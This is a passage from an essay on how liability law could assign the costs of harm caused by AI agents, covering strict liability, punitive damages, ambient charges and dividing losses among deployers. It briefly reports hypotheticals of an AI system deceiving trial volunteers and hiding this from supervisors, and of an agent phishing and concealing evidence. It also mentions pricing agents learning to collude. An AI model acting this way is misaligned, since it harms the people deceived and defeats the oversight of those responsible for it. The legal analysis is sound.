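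In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2019) argues that exempting common activities from strict liability is an error, because it leaves hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas under negligence however dangerous they are. Legislatures could remove the exemption, and a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would do so for developers of the most powerful models. But Shavell would still require the activity to be dangerous, and a single purchasing agent is hardly dangerous, even if ten thousand acting together are. Calo's doubt therefore looks sound for most emergent harm unless legislatures write a specific rule for it. Calo also thinks that negligence can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

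The innovation objection is that a company under strict liability pays for all the harm its product causes but receives only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often, because the many people who benefit from good answers don't pay it for that benefit.

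Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits with subsidies. Excusing companies from paying for part of the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy, since it favors risky products as much as useful ones. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer could collect the money and still make its model refuse the question about medicine. The subsidy would have to depend on what the model did in each kind of case, which would be hard for any government to administer.

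Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument when a general-purpose model provides a lot of useful information for free. His objection is weaker for a company that uses agents to set prices or order parts. Customers pay for most of what such a company provides, so less unpaid benefit would be lost.

Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) makes a narrower objection. American product law can hold a maker strictly liable when its product malfunctions, meaning that the product did not do what the maker intended. Most devices are intended to meet a specification, which they can do even when someone gets hurt. AI safety measures instead have goals such as "do not crash," so every accident counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. The objection is sound against the malfunction test, but not against strict liability in Shavell's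 sense, under which the company pays for the crash with or without the safety measure. A measure that prevents crashes therefore saves the company money.

Ramakrishnan would use negligence law to meet some of the demand for strict liability. If a model behaves in a plainly faulty way, such as by encouraging a user's suicide, he would let the jury infer without further proof that the developer was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without examining its software. This approach would help the victims of a single faulty agent, but not the victims in the pricing case, where no agent appears to malfunction.

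Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single rule for all AI in *Untangling AI Liability*. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use and the harm. This seems right, since the main arguments on both sides depend heavily on what the AI is doing.

### Damages for near misses

No company could pay for the worst accidents, so even strict liability leaves part of the risk with the public. Weil's best-known proposal addresses this with punitive damages, which are paid on top of a victim's compensation, usually as a punishment. Weil would use them to charge a company for the risk of a larger catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

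Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

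The amount of punitive damages depends on where insurable risk ends. Weil told the podcast AXRP, in *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although he used a threshold of $1 trillion in his paper. He would assume a low threshold at first and raise it for companies that could show they had more insurance. He would also award more when the precautions that prevent a small accident would help prevent a large one.

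The arithmetic in the clinical trial example leaves out the probability that a near miss happens and leads to a lawsuit. An award of $2 billion makes the company bear the full $2 billion of risk only if that probability is 100%. If only one in ten such deployments ended that way, the company would expect to pay $200 million. The award would then have to be $20 billion to have the intended effect, and some companies could not pay that either.

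Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. In the example, they are 200 times the compensation. Weil believes that state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness themselves, and that legislatures could change the law sooner.

It is also hard to see how a jury would arrive at a figure like 0.2%. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also argues that any safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Both arguments are reasonable, but experts disagree about catastrophic risk by much more than a factor of two, so the average verdict could be far from the truth.

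Weil concedes that the scheme fails if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first, or if companies can cheaply prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. The scheme suits some emergent harms better than others. An hour's outage of a shared ordering system might reveal the risk of a much longer one, but prices that stay somewhat too high for years are not a sign of anything worse to come.

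In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), Weil called for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### Developer or deployer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi coined the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. A developer can change how a model behaves everywhere it is used, but only a deployer controls an agent's permissions and scale, so the concept does not settle which of them should be liable.

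Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether small businesses with little technical expertise should carry all the risks of the AI they use.

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, the economists Hay and Spier (2005) modeled a product whose users may injure strangers. They found that if users can pay for the harm they do, the law should hold only the users liable. Users who must pay for accidents will pay more for a safer product, so manufacturers have a reason to make their products safer even though nobody can sue them.

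In the counterfeit example, suppose the developer can add a feature that costs 2 per agent and cuts the remaining expected harm from 4 to 1. A strictly liable manufacturer would pay up to 3 more for an agent with this feature, so the developer gains by adding it. If only the developer were liable, the manufacturer would have no reason to check its reports, and the developer would have to charge careful and careless customers the same price unless it could tell them apart.

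The result changes when users cannot pay in full. If the manufacturer could pay only half of any loss, the feature would be worth 1.5 to it, which is less than the feature costs. Hay and Spier propose holding the maker liable for whatever the user cannot pay. The developer would then save 1.5 itself by adding the feature and could charge the manufacturer up to 1.5 more, so the feature would again be worth adding.

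This solution works well if users are alike, and less well if they differ. If the customers who value the product most are also the most dangerous, or the least dangerous, the maker's liability distorts how many people buy it. If some customers are richer than others, the maker's liability distorts how safe the product is. In both cases, Hay and Spier found that it may be better to hold only the users liable.

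AI developers have an advantage over most manufacturers because they often charge by use and can see some of what their customers do, so they could in principle charge risky deployers more. But the theory also requires deployers to know how dangerous an agent is when they buy it, because they will not pay extra to avoid a risk they don't know about. This is often unrealistic. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiments could not have learned about collusion by asking the model or by testing it in isolation.

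Weil would make the developer liable as a last resort. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and an agent that pursues that goal by sending phishing emails, stealing people's identities and hiding the evidence. Under a Rhode Island bill that he helped design, the victims could sue the developer if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen such conduct. They would have to show that the same conduct by a human would be a legal wrong.

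That last condition excludes a lot of emergent harm. A shopkeeper who sees a rival raise its price and then raises their own ordinarily commits no legal wrong, so a developer would not be liable for an agent that did the same.

### Planes, implants and spills

The record of liability in other industries is less encouraging than the theory. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that for widely sold products, lawsuits add little to safety because regulators and the fear of losing customers already keep manufacturers careful. Many victims also have insurance, so they need damages less. Polinsky and Shavell weighed these modest benefits against the expense of the legal system, which they estimated at roughly a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

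This skepticism is notable because Shavell did much to build the theory of liability. But his argument is about products that mainly hurt their buyers. The bystanders in the overload case are not customers, and there may be no regulator either. The expense of lawsuits remains a problem, especially when the harm is spread across many small losses.

Small planes offer an unusually clean test. In 1994, the US Congress barred most lawsuits against their manufacturers once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared planes on either side of this cutoff and found that ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 14%. Owners and pilots apparently became more careful when they could no longer sue, for example by flying less at night and filing more flight plans.

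This confirms that compensation can make victims careless. It is little evidence of whether liability makes manufacturers careful, because they had designed and built the planes long before the exemption applied. And a pilot has far more control over whether an accident happens than a shop owner has over whether someone else's agent reports the shop for counterfeiting.

Medical implants provide evidence for the innovation objection. Around 1990, a small manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other material suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patenting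 fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting of new materials did not change significantly.

For AI, the choice of defendant matters as much as the amount of liability. A supplier that earns very little from a risky use will stop supplying it rather than pay for the harm, which also hurts everyone who depends on the supplier. A model developer that earns a few dollars from a deployer's agents might likewise stop serving that deployer if it were liable for everything the agents did. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines as another useful product that liability probably drove from the market until Congress shielded the manufacturers.

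Toxic spills are the closest of these cases to agents that harm strangers, because the victims usually are not customers and cannot protect themselves. American states adopted strict liability for hazardous waste at different times during the 1980s and 1990s. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to study the rule's effect on accidental chemical releases. They did not find the general decline that the simple theory predicts. Their results suggested that risky work had shifted toward small firms, which have less to lose in a lawsuit.

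Deployers could respond similarly, and more easily. A chemical company that wants to shift its risks needs another firm with tanks and trucks, but a deployer needs only a contractor with an account and few assets. This is one reason Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance.

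## Who pays when no single agent caused the harm?

Under strict liability, the manufacturer in the counterfeit example bore the full cost of its agents' mistakes because no other company's agents contributed to them. When several companies' agents cause a loss together, the law must also set how the companies divide the cost. A bad division can remove their incentive to take care, even if the victims recover all their losses.

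### Four ways to split a loss

In the ten-deployer example, each unrestrained agent adds 10 to outsiders' yearly losses (in thousands of dollars), and restraint costs its deployer 4. Suppose a court makes the ten deployers pay for the total in equal shares. A deployer that restrains its agent lowers the total by 10, but its own bill falls by only 1. Since restraint costs more than it saves the deployer, all ten agents run unrestrained and each deployer pays 10. The outsiders are fully compensated, but society loses 100 a year instead of the 40 it would cost to restrain all ten agents.

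Joint and several liability lets the victims collect the whole loss from any one of the deployers. That deployer can usually recover part of the money from the others, which is called contribution. If contribution evens out the payments, the result is the same as with equal shares. Without contribution, the result depends on whom the victims sue. If they choose at random, each deployer has a one-in-ten chance of paying for everything, so restraining its agent still saves it only 1 on average. If they always sue the richest deployer, that deployer restrains its own agent and pays for the 90 that the other nine cause.

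Under a fault-based rule, only the deployers of unrestrained agents pay, in equal parts. If three agents are unrestrained, the loss is 30 and their deployers pay 10 each. If seven are, the loss is 70 and their deployers again pay 10 each. Restraining an agent therefore always saves its deployer 10, so every deployer does it. The court doesn't have to trace the harm to particular agents, but it does have to find out which deployers restrained theirs.

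An ambient charge is a payment to the state based on the total harm. If each deployer must pay for the whole total, each again saves 10 by restraining its agents, so all of them do, even though nobody can observe which deployers restrain theirs. The state then collects nothing. But if all ten failed to restrain their agents, each would owe 100, and the state would collect 1,000 for a harm of 100.

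| Rule | What restraint saves a deployer | Agents restrained | Total paid if nobody restrains | Bill for each careful deployer if one is careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Joint and several, equal contribution | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Fault-based shares | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Ambient charge | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

An unequal split does slightly better than an equal one, though it may look less fair. A deployer restrains its agent if it bears more than 40% of the total, and an equal split among ten deployers leaves each with only 10%. A court could instead charge two of them half each, which would lead those two to restrain their agents. The loss would fall to 80, and the total cost to society would fall from 100 to 88.

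### Why no exact split works

The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), for teams whose members share what they produce and cannot see how hard the others work. In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, Border (2004) states that if each member bears the cost of their own effort and the members' shares always add up to the team's output, no sharing rule leads every member to make the effort that is best for the team as a whole.

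The short argument uses slopes. The best effort for the team is the level at which a little more would add exactly as much output as it costs:

*∂x/∂a_i = v_i′*

A member who receives only a fraction *s_i′* of each extra dollar of output stops earlier, where

*s_i′ · ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′*

The two conditions agree only if *s_i′* equals 1 for every member, which is impossible with two or more members because they cannot each receive the whole of the same extra dollar.

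Border points out that this covers only smooth sharing rules and gives a longer proof for the rest. The ten deployers illustrate its main idea. If all ten agents are restrained, the loss is zero. If one deployer stops restraining its agent, the loss rises to 10. Since nobody knows who stopped, the rule has to raise every deployer's bill by at least 4, because any deployer whose bill rose by less would profit from stopping. The increases would total at least 40, but the loss is only 10, so no formula that divides the actual loss can keep all ten agents restrained.

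The solution is to collect more than the loss and give the excess to someone outside the group. Border's example pays every member a bonus if the team reaches its best output and nothing otherwise. For the deployers, the equivalent is a fixed fine of 5 each whenever there is any loss. Restraint costs a deployer 4 and avoids the fine if the others do the same, and the state never collects more than 50. But this rule is fragile, because once one deployer fails to show restraint, everyone owes the fine anyway and the other nine can each save 4 by abandoning restraint too. The ambient charge does not have that weakness, because restraint saves a deployer 10 whatever the others do, but it can collect twenty times as much as the fixed fines.

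Holmström assumed that team members care only about average outcomes. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that collecting more than the loss does not always work if members dislike risk. But their dislike of risk makes possible what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when the outcome is bad and does not require money to leave the team. A court seems unlikely to adopt such a scheme.

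Equal shares can be enough, however, when the harm has a threshold, as with the service that copes with five unrestrained agents but fails at the sixth, at a loss of 100. If exactly six agents are unrestrained, any one of their deployers can avoid a bill of 10 by spending 4 on restraint, so five restrained agents is a stable outcome. But ten unrestrained agents is also stable, because no deployer can prevent the failure alone. An ambient charge has the same two stable outcomes, except that each deployer pays 100 instead of 10 in the bad one. The deployers need a way to agree on which five of them will hold back, and larger payments do not provide one.

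Fault-based shares do better. Whenever six or more agents are unrestrained, each of their deployers owes at least 10 and can avoid owing it by spending 4 to restrain their agent. The number of unrestrained agents therefore falls to five without any agreement among deployers.

### Ambient charges for untraceable pollution

Fertilizer washes off many farms into the same stream. A regulator can measure the phosphorus in the water, but usually cannot tell whose field it came from. Kathleen Segerson, whose work, as Karp notes, drew on Holmström's, proposed a charge for this situation in an influential 1988 article. An earlier version, Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, contains the main idea. If *x* is the measured pollution and *X* a target, farm *i* pays

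*t_i · (x − X) + k_i* when pollution is above the target, and

*t_i · (x − X)* when it is not.

The first part is a tax on pollution above the target, which becomes a subsidy below it. The second is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Either part, or a mixture of the two, can give farmers the right incentive if the regulator sets it correctly. Farmers choose their own methods, and the regulator has to monitor only the stream. The charge in the ten-deployer example is the simplest case, with a tax of one dollar per dollar of harm, a target of zero and no fixed penalty.

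A higher target can keep deployers from shutting down worthwhile agents. Suppose that even a restrained agent adds 1 to outsiders' losses, so the total is 10 when every deployer behaves well. With a target of zero, each deployer spends 4 on restraint and pays a charge of 10, although its agent costs society only 5. A deployer whose agent earns 8 would shut it down, even though the agent earns 3 more than it costs society. Making a polluting firm pay for every cancer in its area creates the same problem. With a target of 10, deployers pay no charge when they all behave well, but any one that dropped restraint would still be charged for the full 9 in losses it added.

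Segerson acknowledges that a farmer may owe money because of bad weather, or do nothing and receive a subsidy because of good weather. The subsidies can also cost the state more than the cleaner water is worth, because every farm receives credit for the whole improvement. The regulator must also estimate how much harm pollution does and how each farm affects it. In the overload case, an operator's own faulty hardware would affect payments as the weather does here.

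One advantage of randomness is that it can give each deployer some reason to restrain its agent even when most of the others don't. If the chance of an outage rises gradually with the number of unrestrained agents, instead of jumping at the sixth, each deployer can reduce that chance a little by restraining its own agent.

Economists have tested such charges mainly in laboratories. Spraggon (1998), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, tested four versions and found that they could bring a group's total to the target. But none made every individual comply, so players who did comply could still face large fines.

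*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) shows how much a group charge can take from a player who chose correctly. In the experiment, six players each chose a number. Higher numbers earned a player more, up to a personal maximum, but did more harm to society. Without a charge, the players would have earned the most at a total of 600. The target was 150, and each player paid 0.3 for every unit by which the group exceeded it. Average totals ranged from 151 to 197, depending on whether the players were alike and what they knew about one another, so the charge eliminated about 90% or more of the excess. But at a total of 197, a player who had made the right choice would have owed about 14.0, slightly more than the 13.75 that this choice earned.

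In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found that emissions were close to the optimal level when players could not talk to each other and well below it when they could. This makes sense because when each player pays for the whole harm, the group pays several times over for each unit of harm, so it gains by cutting emissions below the optimal level.

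If players can talk, a much smaller charge may be enough. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, divided the usual charge by the number of polluters, which makes it almost the same as the equal-shares rule. With eight players, each unit of pollution caused harm worth 52 but raised each player's charge by only 6.5. A selfish player would emit 19 units, but the group did best if each player emitted 8. Groups that could chat for free cut their emissions. Emissions fell less when a chat cost each player about 70% of the gain from a round of full cooperation. Among groups that could vote on whether to pay for a chat, those that voted for one cut their emissions about as much as groups that could chat for free.

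Equal shares might therefore work for a few deployers that know one another and meet regularly, such as the main customers of one ordering system. They are less likely to work for hundreds of strangers. In the pricing case they would do harm, because the deployers are rivals and competition authorities try to prevent rivals from meeting to discuss how their software sets prices.

### The Everglades tax

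The best-known real-world scheme resembling an ambient charge covers a farming region in southern Florida, upstream of the Everglades. Under a 1994 state law, farmers there pay a yearly tax on each acre. The law scheduled increases to about $35, but offered credits that could hold the tax near $25 if phosphorus from the whole basin fell by more than the required 25%. As in Segerson's proposal, the credits depended on the basin's total, not on how much phosphorus left each farm.

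The basin has easily met its target. Growing Produce's *BMPs Key to South Florida Water Quality Success* reports an average reduction of 55% over the program's first 20 years, but only 27% in 2016. Another article in the same trade magazine, *Everglades Ag Area Growers Focus on Water Quality*, reports 68% for a different year. Changes in farming alone are unlikely to explain such large swings.

The credits probably contributed little to the improvement. A farm that produces 1% of the basin's phosphorus and cuts its own by half lowers the total by 0.5%. It earns almost nothing for this, and every other farm gets the same credit per acre, which is the equal-shares problem again. The law also requires every farm to use "best management practices," such as testing soil before fertilizing. Under the statute's definition, in a copy published by the EPA (2020), the regional water authority determines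 these practices from research and field tests. This direct regulation of each farm is a more likely cause of the improvement.

The tax also works more like a fixed contribution to the cleanup than a price on harm. According to a Florida Senate analysis of a later amendment, the revenue pays for public water-treatment projects, and the rate will drop to $10 an acre in 2036. Farmers who pay the tax and the costs of the required practices have met their duty to pay for pollution under the state constitution. The Florida Farm Bureau (2026), which represents farmers, says they have invested more than $500 million through the tax and projects on their own land. The Everglades case shows that farmers will accept a tax with collective credits when the sums are modest and predictable. Florida never imposed a full ambient charge, so the case does not show that one would work.

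### Paying damages to the state

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) uses the same arithmetic in a proposal for self-driving cars. In its example, two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000, and the payments cancel out. Each owner still bears only $25,000 of the loss, as if there were no liability, and so has too little reason to buy a safer car or travel less.

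Shavell proposes that each owner pay the $25,000 to the state. Each owner then bears $50,000, including the uncompensated damage to their own car. This also works if the manufacturers pay the state instead, because they would pass the cost on to owners through a per-mile fee. Owners could buy insurance for their own losses, which Shavell considers a cheaper form of compensation than lawsuits.

This is Holmström's problem with a team of two. With ten deployers, ordinary liability dilutes the incentive much more. In the version of the example where the deployers themselves share the loss equally, an unrestrained agent causes a loss of 1 to its own deployer and a combined loss of 9 to the other nine. Under Shavell's rule, its deployer would pay that 9 to the state and so bear the full 10. Shavell notes that the logic holds for any kind of accident and any number of parties, as long as each party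 pays for the total loss.

He nevertheless hesitates to recommend the rule beyond self-driving cars. Everyone involved in an accident would want to hide it, since together they would save as much as their total losses. Accidents between self-driving cars are hard to hide because the cars record their movements electronically. Whether deployers' agents leave such records depends on what the law requires them to log. He also expects less benefit when injurers and victims are different people, because ordinary strict liability then works fairly well. That reservation applies to accidents with one injurer. If ten deployers injure a bystander, they still split the damages, so each still has a weak incentive to prevent the harm.

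Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls the proposal so outlandish that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He traces the idea to a 1990 article by Finsinger and Pauly, who wanted both parties to an accident to pay for the full loss, with the state collecting the money. He observes that if they and Shavell are right, liability law has developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years. But the theory allows compensation for victims who are outsiders with no influence on the harm. In the ten-deployer example, the state could give the outsiders 100 of the 1,000 and keep the rest. It should not give them the full amount, because they would then profit from every failure.

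The overload case is the best candidate for such a charge on AI agents, because the service's operator can measure how long an outage lasts and usually knows which accounts were active. In the pricing case, a regulator would have to estimate what prices would have been under competition, and might mistake a rise in costs for collusion. The chain case has no shared environment to measure, and the companies involved may differ each time.

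Charging every deployer for the whole loss is a problem wherever there are many deployers. If 5,000 deployers use a service and an outage costs outsiders $1 million, the charges would total $5 billion. A regulator could reduce the rate, but not by much. In the ten-deployer example, if the charge were below 40% of the harm, restraint would cost a deployer more than it saved. Deployers would also have a strong incentive to merge their operations. If all ten hired one contractor to run their agents and only the contractor owed the charge, the total charge would fall from 1,000 to 100, and the contractor would have a strong reason to restrain all the agents. This would help an overloaded service, but it would create a monopoly in a market where the agents set prices.

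A charge might do more good as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a policy that lets polluters try to meet a target voluntarily and imposes an ambient tax only if they fail. The companies that use an ordering service, for instance, could agree on limits among themselves, knowing they would be charged if outages continued.

Administering a tax is more manageable. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that governments already know how to assess and collect taxes, and that the money could pay for oversight of AI. It adds that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. But it warns that companies may move to places with lower taxes, and deployers could easily do this.

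### What courts can do

Courts cannot levy an ambient charge, but they have experience with losses that have several causes. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz analyzed the courts' options for companies that dump waste at the same site. They concluded that if all the companies can pay, a negligence rule can lead each of them to take the right amount of care, while strict liability generally cannot. This is because a careful company owes nothing under negligence, as under the fault-based rule, but still pays a share of the damage the others do under strict liability.

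This reverses the ranking for a single injurer, where strict liability was slightly better than negligence. When many deployers cause harm together, strict liability with equal shares could lead them to take less care than negligence would. But negligence still leaves activity levels unchecked, and reasonable care is especially hard to define in the pricing case, where it is unclear what a seller should have told its agent to do.

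Joint and several liability makes more sense when combined with negligence. It can be harsh. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a defendant who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss may have to pay $99,000 if the victim bears another 1% of the fault and the main culprit has no money. Many American states have therefore moved toward proportionate liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. But Nguyen and colleagues note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally follow this rule, make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

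The harshness can make up for poor evidence. Suppose a court has only a one in five chance of identifying each unrestrained agent. If each deployer it catches pays only for the 10 that its own agent added, running an unrestrained agent costs 2 on average. That is less than the cost of restraint, so nobody restrains. Suppose instead that the deployers it catches must together pay for the whole loss, including the part caused by those it missed. If all ten agents are unrestrained, the court has an 89% chance of catching at least one, and each deployer expects to pay 8.9. Deployers then have reason to restrain their agents until only two holdouts remain, who each expect to pay 3.6, less than the cost of restraint. This prevents 80% of the harm, whereas proportionate liability prevented none of it with the same evidence.

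Others have to pay for the holdouts who escape liability, so a careless company could owe far more than the harm it caused. The calculation also assumes that the deployers held liable can pay, but those with few assets may not be able to.

Market-share liability is another way to assign liability when evidence is missing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. The drug caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

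Over many such cases, each company pays for roughly the harm it did, even if nobody matches a victim with a manufacturer. For AI agents, the rule would give deployers the right incentive when they decide how many agents to run, but too little incentive to restrain them. Suppose all agents are unrestrained and each deployer's share of the bill equals its share of the agents. A deployer that adds one more agent then pays 10 more, which is exactly the harm the agent adds. But a deployer that restrains one of ten agents still has a tenth of the market, so it saves only 1 of the 10 in harm it prevents.

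A better measure of market share could solve this. If restraint means sending fewer requests, a court could divide the damages according to requests instead of agents, and a deployer that held back would pay less. The operator of an overloaded service may have the request counts. The legal argument for market-share liability is harder to apply to agents. One particular company made the pills that harmed each DES daughter, but emergent harm may have no single culprit, even in principle. Most American courts have been reluctant to extend market-share liability to products other than DES.

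The US Superfund law of 1980 shows how expensive joint and several liability can be to run. It makes past and present owners of a contaminated site, the companies that sent waste there and some of those that transported it liable for the cleanup, whether or not they were careless. Each is usually liable for the whole bill if nobody can separate the harm each caused. The government could concentrate on a few large companies, which then sued others, sometimes by the hundred, for a share of the cost. All of them also had reason to sue their insurers. Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the RAND Corporation found in 1992 that 88% of what insurers had spent on Superfund claims went to lawyers and other transaction costs. For the very large industrial companies in their study, transaction costs were 21% of spending.

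Superfund let the government recover money without proving whose barrel had leaked. Most of the expense came from dividing the bill afterwards. This could be even more expensive among deployers of AI agents, because waste at least has a volume to argue about. Congress later gave the government more power to settle early with companies that had contributed very little waste. A law on AI agents could avoid much of the litigation by setting the formula for dividing the bill in advance, although in the ten-deployer example, equal shares would save legal fees without preventing any harm.

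### When agents choose other agents

All these rules depend on someone being able to list the companies involved. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which this is difficult. A coordinating agent divides a request into parts and passes them to specialized agents that other companies built. It chooses these agents while it works, so no person selects or approves the combination. A deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

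Several legal doctrines are then hard to apply. Product law distinguishes the maker of a component from the company that assembles the finished product, but here no company chose the components. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work because they authorized the work, but it is unclear who authorized an agent three steps down a chain of delegation. Courts can hold several wrongdoers responsible for one loss, but the victim must show what each contributed, and there may be no record of the messages between agents.

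Gabison and Xian suggest a partial solution based on the law of hiring. A company that picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks others, Gabison and Xian would apply the rules on negligent supervision, so the company would still have to take reasonable care over what its agent does. But a deployer could argue that the other company's agent was more like an independent contractor, whose mistakes are usually not the client's responsibility. And a duty to supervise one's own agent does not help much when every agent in the chain acted reasonably.

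*Operational Agency* proposes that investigators draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another. They would then examine each system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features, as evidence of what the humans behind it intended, foresaw and took care to prevent. This could help a court decide which deployers had restrained their agents, and so make it more practical to divide a loss by fault, but it cannot divide a loss for which nobody was at fault.

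Anita Srinivasan suggests three rules legislators could choose from: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The ten-deployer example helps explain an advantage of the presumption. A company that bears the whole loss has the full incentive to prevent it, and the coordinator's developer can influence which other agents the coordinator picks. The developer could exclude agents that lack a good record, or require their owners to share the cost of failures.

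For the same reason, the coordinator's deployer may sometimes be a better choice than its developer. The deployer decides how much to delegate and whether to limit the agent to approved partners. Both versions of the presumption fit the chain case, but neither helps in the overload or pricing case, where no agent coordinates the others.

### How juries divide fault

In American courts, juries often divide fault among the parties, so the results of a fault-based rule depend on how jurors think about AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans who acted as jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accident, such as the loss of important business files. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault,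 and divided the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI system in at least one story. When the AI system was removed as a party, some of its blame went to the user or the victim in 73% of these cases, rather than all of it going to the deployer. This is partly because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage, but in 27% of the cases the user or the victim received more than a proportional share.

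Jurors were unpredictable when they had to reassign the AI's share of the fault. Three of them first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After they reassigned the AI's 15%, the deployer's share was 55% for one juror, 47% for another and 30% for the third. A deployer that expects its share of the blame to shrink in this way has less reason to take care, and a victim who is assigned some of that blame usually receives less compensation.

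The researchers also told some jurors about rules such as joint and several liability, and showed them how their percentages would affect the payments. These jurors rarely invented a little fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect everything from it. Only 10 of 258 verdicts moved across a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when blame shifts from the deployer to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims.

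Each story had only one deployer, so the experiment is indirect evidence about harm involving many deployers. Jurors answered questions about whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When jurors rated one party worse than another on these questions, they gave it at least as much blame 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. But when a juror judged two parties to be alike on every question, the juror gave them shares of blame within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random.

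The parties in these comparisons had different roles, and jurors might treat ten similar deployers more equally. If they didn't, letting them choose percentages would make each deployer's share unpredictable, on top of the cost of every lawsuit. A legislature could avoid this by asking jurors only which deployers had been careless, and dividing the loss among them by a fixed formula.

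## What must deployers pay for under current law?

Before a court can divide a loss among several deployers, the victim must show that at least one of them is liable. As of December 2026, legislators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have not written a general liability rule for harm that emerges between different companies' agents. Victims must rely on negligence, contract, product liability and competition law, most of which developed for cases with an identifiable culprit.

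### Negligence and purely financial loss

In the United States, a plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

Deployers will often reply that nobody could have foreseen what their agents did. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice. This argument grows stronger with each incident, and it could also apply to high prices because several experiments have shown pricing agents learning to avoid competition. The buyer would still have to say what a careful seller would have done differently.

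Causation may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The most recent Restatement of American tort law gives the example of three people who each carelessly lean on a parked car until it rolls over a cliff. Any two would have been enough, so no one person was necessary, but each counts as a cause under the Restatement. Ten unrestrained agents are in the same position if they use a service that six would bring down. A court that followed the Restatement could therefore find that every careless deployer caused the outage.

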